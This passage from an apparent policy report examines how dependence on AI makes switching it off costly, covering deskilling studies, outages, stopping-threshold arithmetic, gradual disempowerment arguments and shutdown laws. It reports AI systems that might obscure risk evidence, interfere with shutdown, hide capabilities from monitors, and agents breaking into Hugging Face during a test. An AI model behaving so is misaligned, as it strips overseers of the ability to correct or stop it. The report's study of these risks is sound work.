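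A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when AI is introduced and then taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
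|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more while the AI was on. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Of the 13 doctors, six ended with a lower rate than they started with, five with a higher rate and two with about the same rate.

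Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. If so, a hospital that switches off this kind of AI should expect its doctors to perform worst in the first days or weeks. Neither study shows how long recovery would take.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows for a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%. AI had not raised their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 25 or fewer examinations each after the AI was removed. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of experience since the trial began, which could hide a loss of skill.

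### Do new staff learn the work?

Someone who has never done a job without AI has no old skill to recover. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe an experiment, run for an Anthropic research programme, that tested how well people learn with AI. They asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' programming experience, but Trio was new to all of them.

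A random half of the participants could use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete, correct answer. All participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to finish as fast as possible. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that matters most for someone who has to check an AI's work or take it over. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

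Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them. Screen recordings showed that scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations, or had it write code and then worked out how the code worked, averaged between 65% and 86%. Those who had it do the tasks or fix the errors averaged between 24% and 39%. But participants chose their own approach, so the difference may be because the keenest learners asked more questions.

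The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month in a job. The assistant was an older chat model, GPT-4o, and people who hand whole projects to a modern agent probably get even less practice.

Evidence from longer periods is less clear. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI help generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to teams in two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better results without AI. Such contests may select for people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

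*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and that cheaper help led people to ask more often. A hospital or bank that gives new staff unlimited access to AI may therefore make them less likely to learn.

New staff also learn from colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 junior software developers. Most said that they learned less deeply through AI than through reading and trial and error. Twelve said they no longer ask senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, because AI answers those questions. If the AI is switched off, the questions will go back to senior staff, who may have no time set aside for them.

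### When AI teaches

Some people keep what they gained from using AI after they lose access to it. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a study of AI outages, cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers. Those who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

By contrast, Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data-science tasks with AI but could not maintain that standard without it. Practice may explain the difference. A support worker repeatedly sees the same kinds of problem and soon finds out whether an answer satisfied the customer, which are the conditions under which Bainbridge expected people to learn.

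AI may help to train doctors too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

### People who can do the work but don't want to

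METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem while trying to measure how much time AI saves. From August 2025, it asked 57 experienced developers to list tasks from their own software projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. It paid them $50 an hour.

More developers declined to join a METR study than an earlier one because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said these tasks would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

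These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most had learned to program long before such tools existed. That makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation. Lower pay than the earlier study's $150 an hour probably put some people off, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

The developers were unwilling to give up AI's time savings, though the measured savings were modest. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for developers who had also been in the earlier study and 4% less for new recruits, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR believes the true saving was larger, because developers had held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

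A nurse on shift can't refuse to check for sepsis nearly as easily as a volunteer can turn down $50 an hour, so unwillingness at work is more likely to appear as delay and lower standards. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both among ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea who gave them up for four working days. One participant put tasks off until the study was over, another gave up organising information, and some stopped polishing their writing. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take by hand, and one had to change her schedule or work overtime.

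One student in the group said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't really want to learn how. Others understood their work better without the AI, and two found colleagues more helpful than it had been.

Oh and colleagues chose people who depended heavily on chatbots, so their results don't describe the average worker. The participants also knew the AI would be back in four days, so they could reasonably put tasks off until then.

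### What happened when AI suddenly stopped

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks. Economists used the ban to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program ready for others to install, and on an average day only about 2.4% of the developers in this group published one. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their work did not change significantly.

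The two economists replaced that paper with a larger analysis of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It found no significant change in overall output during the first four working days, though Italians resolved fewer reported faults and requests. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers or distracting them.

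*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole of Italy's ChatGPT ban and followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal. It estimated that losing ChatGPT cut programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. The second result suggests that ChatGPT had been helping people try unfamiliar work, but it doesn't show how well they understood that work.

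Both results could be right. In the first days, programmers can finish work they have already planned, and losing the tool may matter more when they start something new. The studies also measured output differently and compared Italy with different countries, so the length of the period studied may not fully explain why their results differ.

Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also jumped. Many employers forbid both on work computers, and search figures don't measure how many programmers got round the ban. Bonabi and colleagues' checks suggested that workarounds had little effect on their estimates. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, also remained available throughout. ChatGPT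 was only four months old, so hardly anyone had had time to forget how to work without it.

By 2025 and 2026, programmers had relied on AI for much longer. Wu compared 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people run automatic trading programs. Ethereum records each new program's release and every trade it makes, so Wu could study building programs and running them separately.

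On a day with an eight-hour AI outage, about a third fewer accounts than usual released a new trading program. The number was down by about a third again two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading normally. Releases of other kinds of software on Ethereum did not change either, so a general slowdown on those days is a less likely explanation.

These traders used AI to build their products but not to run them, so losing it delayed new products without stopping the old ones. A hospital that uses AI only to write its software would have the same protection, but one that uses AI to score patients would not.

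Wu can't see which traders used which AI service, or whether they switched to another. The drop also doesn't show that they couldn't write the code themselves, because most people expect an outage to end within hours and may sensibly choose to wait. A permanent withdrawal would test skill better because it would remove that reason to wait, but the nearest example, the Italian ban, came too early to serve as that test.

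Losing the best model matters less if a slightly weaker one remains. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared 297 developers who had used Claude Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used the older Opus 4.8, and found no gain in output from the newer model. However, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, only three days after its release.

### Work that people never did

Some AI functions have no human version to go back to. Epic's sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes, which comes to 38,400 scores a day in a hospital with 400 patients. If a nurse needed five minutes for each score, the hospital would need 400 nurses working eight-hour shifts every day.

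Hospital staff could never check patients as often as the model does, so they haven't lost that ability by relying on it. They checked less often before the model, and a fallback can reasonably aim for that older standard. Bank staff could never score 100,000 payments a day either, so a bank that handles that many uses spending limits as its fallback instead of manual review.

The older standard may no longer be enough if the institution has changed since. Suppose the hospital now keeps sicker patients on ordinary wards because the model monitors them so closely. Checking patients every four hours, as nurses did before the hospital bought the model, would then be more dangerous than it used to be, even if the nurses were just as skilled.

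### Which losses are real?

The best-supported loss is that people learn less when AI does the work for them. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned programmers to work with or without AI, so the AI very probably lowered the scores of those who used it. Applying this to a whole generation of staff is still an inference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people without showing what they have learned. It does not claim that AI is already reducing learning at scale.

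The next strongest evidence is that some people are unwilling to work without AI. METR observed this directly in people who clearly had the skill, but those people were free to refuse. The evidence that experienced people lose their skills is weaker, because it rests mainly on one before-and-after study in Poland, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting effect.

The loss of posts to AI is mostly inferred. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys on chatbots to Danish employment records and found no effect on earnings or working hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, ruling out any effect larger than 2%. Employers had reorganised tasks and given people new ones, so the staff were still there and could in principle have gone back to their old work. The records stop in about late 2024, before AI agents could do a day's programming, and a national average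 can hide deep cuts in one department.

The thin evidence of lost staff posts is little comfort, because this loss would be the slowest to repair. An endoscopist who is out of practice may regain the skill within months, and a reluctant programmer can start work the same day. But a hospital that has let a third of its radiologists go has to hire replacements, and if every hospital in the region has done the same, it may have to wait years for new radiologists to train.

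## Does dependence make those in charge less willing to switch AI off?

Switching AI off causes more disruption when an organisation depends on it, so the people in charge need stronger grounds to do it, and some of their reluctance is reasonable. The evidence on whether they keep AI running longer than the disruption justifies comes from AI incidents and from older technology, and none of it measures dependence directly.

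### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose a hospital suspects that one of its AI functions is faulty. Let *p* be the chance that the suspicion is right, *H* the harm that a stop would then prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping. On average, stopping pays if

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*.

The stopping threshold, *C* / *H*, is the lowest probability of harm that justifies stopping the function. Suppose *H* is 100 and, soon after the hospital buys the function, *C* is 2 in the same unit. A 2% chance of harm is then enough to justify stopping it. A few years later, the hospital has cut posts and its staff are out of practice, so *C* has risen to 30. The hospital now has to be 30% sure, although the danger is the same.

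If the hospital has a 10% suspicion about the function, it should stop it in the first case and keep it running in the second. If the hospital made a mistake, it was in earlier letting the function become more disruptive to stop.

A partial shutdown can bring the threshold back down. If the hospital can switch off only the riskiest use of the function, and doing so causes 5 units of harm but prevents 80 of the 100 units a fault would cause, the shutdown is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 5/80, or 6.25%. Stopping everything would prevent another 20 units of harm but cause another 25, so it isn't worth doing even if the hospital is certain of the fault. When a full stop caused only 2 units of harm, the partial one had no advantage. Partial shutdowns are therefore most useful to the institutions that depend most on AI.

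Waiting also raises the level of suspicion needed to justify a full stop. If the loss from a stop starts at 2 units and rises by 1 a month, a steady 10% suspicion justifies stopping only during the first eight months. Managers who want better evidence have to gather it faster than this threshold rises.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives equal weight to the disruption from switching off the AI and the harm from leaving it on, but managers experience them differently. Everyone on the ward sees the disruption immediately, while the harm may come later or never. If switching off the AI prevents harm, nobody can identify the patients who were saved, and the accounts show only what the stop cost.

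Managers may also be blamed more for the losses from a stop than for the harm from a fault. Suppose a stop causes a loss of 5 and a fault left running causes a loss of 100, so the AI should be stopped once the chance of a fault reaches 5%. A manager who bears the whole loss from a stop but expects to answer for only a quarter of the harm from a fault will compare 5 with 25, and wait until the chance reaches 20%. When the losses from a stop fall mostly on others, as they did with the US government's order against Fable 5, those in charge may instead stop the AI too soon.

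A supplier gains bargaining power when its customers depend on it. If leaving a supplier would cost a bank 30, the supplier can raise its price by almost that much before the bank would save money by leaving. The bank may also find it harder to insist on seeing test results. Perez points out that airlines don't build their own aircraft, but they have engineers and flight data that they can use to challenge the manufacturer. A bank or hospital can't inspect the AI model it uses, so it has to rely on the provider's account.

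The AI may also produce the evidence that people use to judge it, which can make *p* look too small. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 62 of them, the same share that Epic's model caught in the Boston test. If staff rely on the alerts and record half of the 38 missed cases as something else, the hospital will have only 81 sepsis cases on file, and the model will seem to have caught 77% of them.

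AI developers may face the same difficulty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, warns that AI might one day do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might be good at obscuring evidence. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence for these assessments. Perez considers this a poor defence against a system that can obscure the evidence.

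Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation can therefore keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet still find it hard to intervene. They don't think this is inevitable. Independent fallbacks, staff who still know the work and rehearsed transitions make switching it off less disruptive, so those in charge are more willing to do it.

### What AI incidents can show

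Perez found that nobody stopped the AI in about 80% of 1,213 harmful incidents. This is weaker evidence of reluctance than it appears, because Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the system before the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as "no stop" because the harm was already over.

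Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents separately under rules that Perez had fixed beforehand. They agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Even agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the coding in five. Perez chose difficult cases deliberately, so that error rate can't be applied to the whole catalogue.

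The 80% figure is fairly robust. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share without a stop was 82.6%. Resolving the doubtful cases the other way would raise the overall figure to about 86%.

The most direct evidence about willingness comes from the 340 incidents in which somebody had a usable way to stop the system and didn't use it, but the coding is also weakest here. In 273 of the 972 incidents in which the system wasn't stopped, the models disagreed about whether a stop had been available or merely possible. If an operator could have switched off its own system but no law required it to, either answer is defensible. Where no other rule settled such a case, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, so 340 is probably too high. Of the other 632 incidents, Perez found that 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology.

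The study did not record how much people relied on the AI. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes or false information, which hospitals and banks do not depend on to operate. To isolate the effect of dependence, a researcher would have to record what losses or disruption stopping the AI would have caused in each incident and whether a fallback existed, then compare similarly dangerous incidents.

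Perez did record how independently each system acted. Systems were stopped in 18% of incidents involving tools that only produce an output, 23% of those involving systems that help a person decide, and 32% of those involving agents. More autonomous systems were stopped more often, although the models classified autonomy less reliably than they classified what had stopped a system. Autonomy is also a poor measure of dependence, since a city can do without driverless taxis for a month, but a bank that lost a simple fraud score would notice the effects by the next morning.

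### Pilots who land anyway

Aviation has a clearly defined stop that pilots can nearly always carry out. If an aircraft is coming in too fast or too high, for example, its approach is *unstable*, and airline policy generally requires a *go-around*, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb away and try again. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots go around in only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and the pilots would go around in about 12 of them.

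Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, estimate that go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away, could prevent 54% of all accidents. They cite a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the runway. A decision to go around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis multiply that figure by the share of all accidents that happen during approach and landing, about 65%. Their estimate is probably too high, because it applies the rate for runway excursions to every kind of approach and landing accident.

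The project surveyed pilots and airline managers to find out why they ignored the policy. Pilots were not very aware of the danger and thought the criteria were unrealistic. Managers were mostly disengaged, and the industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal.

Pilots are more likely to lose control during a go-around than in other phases of flight, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one of every ten go-arounds. Blajev and Curtis therefore say that pilots should go around only when continuing is more dangerous, which is the same comparison as in the stopping rule. They also found that existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. Some of the 388 crews who continued were probably right to do so.

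Dependence explains little of this behaviour, because a go-around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, and the passengers still reach their destination. People can neglect a stop even when it causes little disruption and their employer has ordered it in advance. An institution that depends heavily on an AI function should expect people to neglect its stopping rules at least as often.

The proposed remedies would also suit AI. Blajev and Curtis think automatic warnings of an unstable approach could be the most effective single measure. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and to follow up, without punishment, every unstable approach that ends in a landing. Similarly, a hospital could have software report when an AI function passes an agreed error limit. It could also ask managers for a short explanation whenever they leave the function on after such a report, whereas at present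 the person who switches something off usually has to explain.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office kept using a faulty system for far longer. It introduced Horizon, conventional accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often made the people who ran the branch pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Branches were still using Horizon in 2024, when Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

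Horizon's records were the main evidence against people who said that Horizon was wrong. A shortfall could mean a software fault or a theft, and for years the Post Office treated it as theft. More errors therefore led the Post Office to suspect more people of theft, and did little to make it suspect the software. The harm also fell mostly on people outside the Post Office's management.

Thousands of branches needed Horizon to trade, so withdrawing it overnight would have been very expensive. But the Post Office could have shut it down partially, by keeping the software running for daily business and no longer treating its figures as proof of theft. That would have cost far less and prevented the worst of the harm, so dependence on Horizon can't explain why the Post Office went on prosecuting. A more likely reason is that admitting the faults would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction,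 and each new case made them harder to admit.

### Could a whole society become unable to stop?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry about dependence from single institutions to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People can steer these systems deliberately, by voting or striking, but the systems' need for human work also protects people without anyone planning it.

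That protection weakens if AI does the work more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and the winners can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over the systems they live in, even if no AI seeks power.

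Kulveit and colleagues argue that once people expect AI to take over a task, companies stop training staff for it and students stop choosing it, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". A hospital could therefore lose its future supply of radiologists before AI can replace them. Those radiologists would be the fallback if the AI were switched off, so a stop would start to become more disruptive before the AI could even do the job.

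*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which nobody decides to give up control. People who stay independent of AI have fewer offspring in normal times, by a fraction *c*, but only they reproduce when AI fails. If a share *x* of the population is independent and AI fails in a fraction *q* of generations, long-run growth depends on

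(1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *cx*) + *q* × ln(*x*).

Growth is highest when the independent share is *x* = *q* / *c*, where *q* is the fraction of generations with a failure and *c* is the cost. With failures in 1% of generations and a cost of 20%, the best share for growth is only 5%. The model also assumes that people's power to restrain AI is proportional to the independent share, so the share that is best for growth may be too small to keep AI under control.

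A hospital that keeps enough nurses for manual checks pays for them every year to prepare for a failure that may not come for decades. A competitor that cuts those nurses will look more efficient until the failure comes. Neither the model nor Kulveit and colleagues' argument measures whether this is happening.

### Replies to the argument

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a response on the Alignment Forum, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would, because people would still own the companies and hold government office. Truthful AI systems would warn these leaders that they were losing control, and there would be few enough leaders to agree on a remedy. The response guesses that all of humanity losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either a small group seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

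It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand the danger better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. This is persuasive if evidence grows faster than the cost of stopping, but a gradual problem may also give people longer to become dependent. In the hospital whose costs rose by 1 a month, managers who were 10% sure at the start and 25% sure two years later would have had a good case for a full stop at the start but not two years later, because the threshold had by then risen to 26%.

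Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people also organise, resist and change their minds, so a society would be unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička supports this with historical analogies and doesn't try to predict what AI will do. Jedlička also lists lock-in and people's attachment to AI among the forces that will matter, which suggests that people could bitterly contest attempts to withdraw it.

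Others question whether keeping the power to stop AI is the right aim. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. A hospital, for instance, mainly needs to control how quickly patients with sepsis get treatment, which it could do with or without a particular model. The Alignment Forum response goes further and suggests that refusing to hand decisions to trustworthy, more competent AI could be a grave mistake. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), compares a peaceful loss of human power to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret.

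If the AI is better than the alternative, those in charge are right to be reluctant to switch it off. But the institution has to be able to find out when the AI is no longer better, and to act on it.

### When the AI stops itself

Dependence also complicates a proposal to make advanced AI safer. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests giving an AI the main goal of being switched off and the secondary goal of doing useful work. Its developers would make the off switch hard to reach, so an AI with modest abilities would give up and do the work, while one with dangerous abilities would reach the switch and turn itself off. Conitzer prefers this partly because people may misjudge when to stop an AI or be tempted to keep it running for its benefits.

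The same temptation could undo the proposal, because after a shutdown the developers might make the switch harder to reach and start the AI again. Conitzer also imagines an AI that fails to reach the switch for years, while people come to depend on it for their survival, and then finally reaches it.

As a partial answer, Conitzer suggests returning to a slightly less capable model, provided the damage isn't too immediate. This might fail if the AI reached the switch because of something new in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, since older models could then use it too. Conitzer therefore recommends obstacles that an AI will overcome either at once or never, so that the shutdown comes before anyone has had time to rely on the AI.

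### Reasons to expect less reluctance

Rival suppliers make it easier to give up a model. Other companies' models took over most of the Pentagon's classified work from Claude in about six months, even though some staff stalled, and many users of Fable 5 could go back to an older model the same night. Switching may also become easier as AI gets better at rewriting prompts and tests for a new model, work that programmers have had to do by hand.

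Competing suppliers reduce dependence on any one supplier, but not on AI. A bank with three approved fraud models might be able to drop any one of them at a cost of 2, but face a cost of 30 if it had to drop all three. The larger cost applies if a court bans the function or all three models share a fault.

Institutions also obeyed orders to stop in 2026, even when they disagreed with them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, and Perez reports that OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. These cases are better evidence of obedience than of willingness. Defying a legal order brings penalties, so an order can work even where stopping is very disruptive. OpenAI's delay also caused unusually little disruption, because no customer yet relied on the unreleased model.

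The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is better evidence that people can stop using something an industry relies on. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded every aircraft of the type on preliminary evidence. But the regulator acted only after the second fatal crash, and it didn't have to run an airline without the aircraft. COMPAS, the software that American courts used to predict reoffending, had no comparable crisis, because its errors were spread over many defendants and many years. The courts that would have had to give it up also heard the challenges to it.

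## What does the law require of those who may have to stop an AI system?

A law on stopping AI can give someone the power to order a stop, require a company to build the means of stopping, or require an institution to keep its service going afterwards. The third matters most to a hospital that has lost its sepsis alerts, but legislators have hardly addressed it.

Perez surveyed forty sets of rules on AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding rule on stopping an AI system.

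| Law | Who orders or carries out the stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Deployer, provider, national authority or European Commission | A high-risk system, or the supply of a general-purpose model |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency may request it, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to | A system or service, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
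| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | Science minister, after an investigation | A breach of the Act's safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force 2026) | Developer and provider, or a state agency | A system that has had a serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Provider or regulators | Illegal content, or the whole service if the provider refuses to correct it |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Provider or regulators | A service with a major security threat, or one whose provider refuses to correct violations |
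| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | Provider, within 96 hours | A licensee's use of a system that it has altered so that it can't label AI content |

The EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law apply to AI systems that are already running. The other four apply to a service or someone's use of it. Perez left out laws on particular activities that now involve AI, so the true number of stopping rules is higher. For example, Texas can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe driverless vehicle under its transport code.

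### The power to order a stop

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system within 15 working days at most. A recall can include disabling a system that customers are already using. If the system is *high-risk*, the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses, the authority can demand changes even when the system complies with the Act.

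Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the provider of a *general-purpose model*, one that can do many kinds of task, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. One such order could remove the model behind hundreds of AI functions in different institutions. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States has no comparable power, which is why the government relied on export controls in June 2026. An executive order issued that month sets up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither state's law gives the office that receives the report the power to interrupt the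 model.

A Californian bill, *SB 1011*, would have let the state's utilities regulator prohibit a power or gas company from using an AI model that harmed service, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026). DiFeliciantonio's *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (2026) reports that the bill would also have required human oversight of high-risk decisions. A similar bill had stalled the year before. The senator behind SB 1011 asked for it to go to the inactive file on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

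### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding what it can do from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage.

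The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, and incidents during structured tests don't count. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face two days before Lieu introduced the bill, but the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might therefore not have covered the break-in.

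The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a model in its first year on sale. The government acted against Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The bill lets the department update its definitions every year, so the Secretary could close this gap by treating a new model and its predecessors as one technology.

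A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Defying the order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. If the developer took the full 48 hours to object, a mistaken order could stand for a week before the Secretary answered. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill gives the right to petition only to the company under the order, so a hospital using the model could not petition.

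At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress began in January. After that it would lapse and have to be reintroduced, although Lieu will by then hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Broadband Breakfast also describes a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose original text would stop states from adding their own rules on AI audits and incident reports. Lieu opposes federal standards that would prevent states from going further.

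### The means of stopping

Legal authority to stop an AI system is of little use if nobody has the technical means to do it. Perez found that institutions usually lacked the authority rather than the technology to stop harmful AI, but this varied with the kind of harm. Among incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, technology was what was missing in 11 of 139 cases of economic harm, 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and 30 of 35 cases involving agents. These groups are small, and Perez had not planned the comparison in advance, but the results suggest that a law on agents or machines has to require the means of stopping them as well as grant the authority.

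Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the deployer's staff can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". No public authority has the right to use the button or procedure.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. When a sepsis model stops producing scores, the software may be in a safe state while the ward misses cases. For an agent that orders supplies, whether the state is safe depends on at what point staff cut it off and what they do about the orders already sent. A provider could reasonably design the stop button to show a warning on every screen that used the function's output, but the Act doesn't specify this.

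Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. The hospital must also promptly inform the supplier and the authority. It may keep its other AI running, so the duty is to carry out a partial shutdown. The article makes no exception for a hospital whose fallback isn't ready.

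Perez criticises the duty because it leaves the hospital to find the danger by itself, although the provider writes the instructions and runs the tests. Perez would give deployers such as the hospital access to the provider's test records and oblige the authority to investigate when a deployer presents credible evidence. The law can also put the duty to act on the wrong company. A firm that sells a high-risk system under its own name, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties for that system, even if another company still runs the model and is better able to stop it.

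These duties have yet to take effect. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI used in credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The law may therefore not require a stop button on a European hospital's diagnostic tool for nearly two more years.

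California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every version of it under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. That would have been difficult, because a developer can see how many requests a hospital sends but not necessarily which wards depend on the answers.

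The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending a single pattern of use is the closest to a partial shutdown. It could let a provider block use of a model for attacks on computer networks while hospitals continued to summarise notes with the same model.

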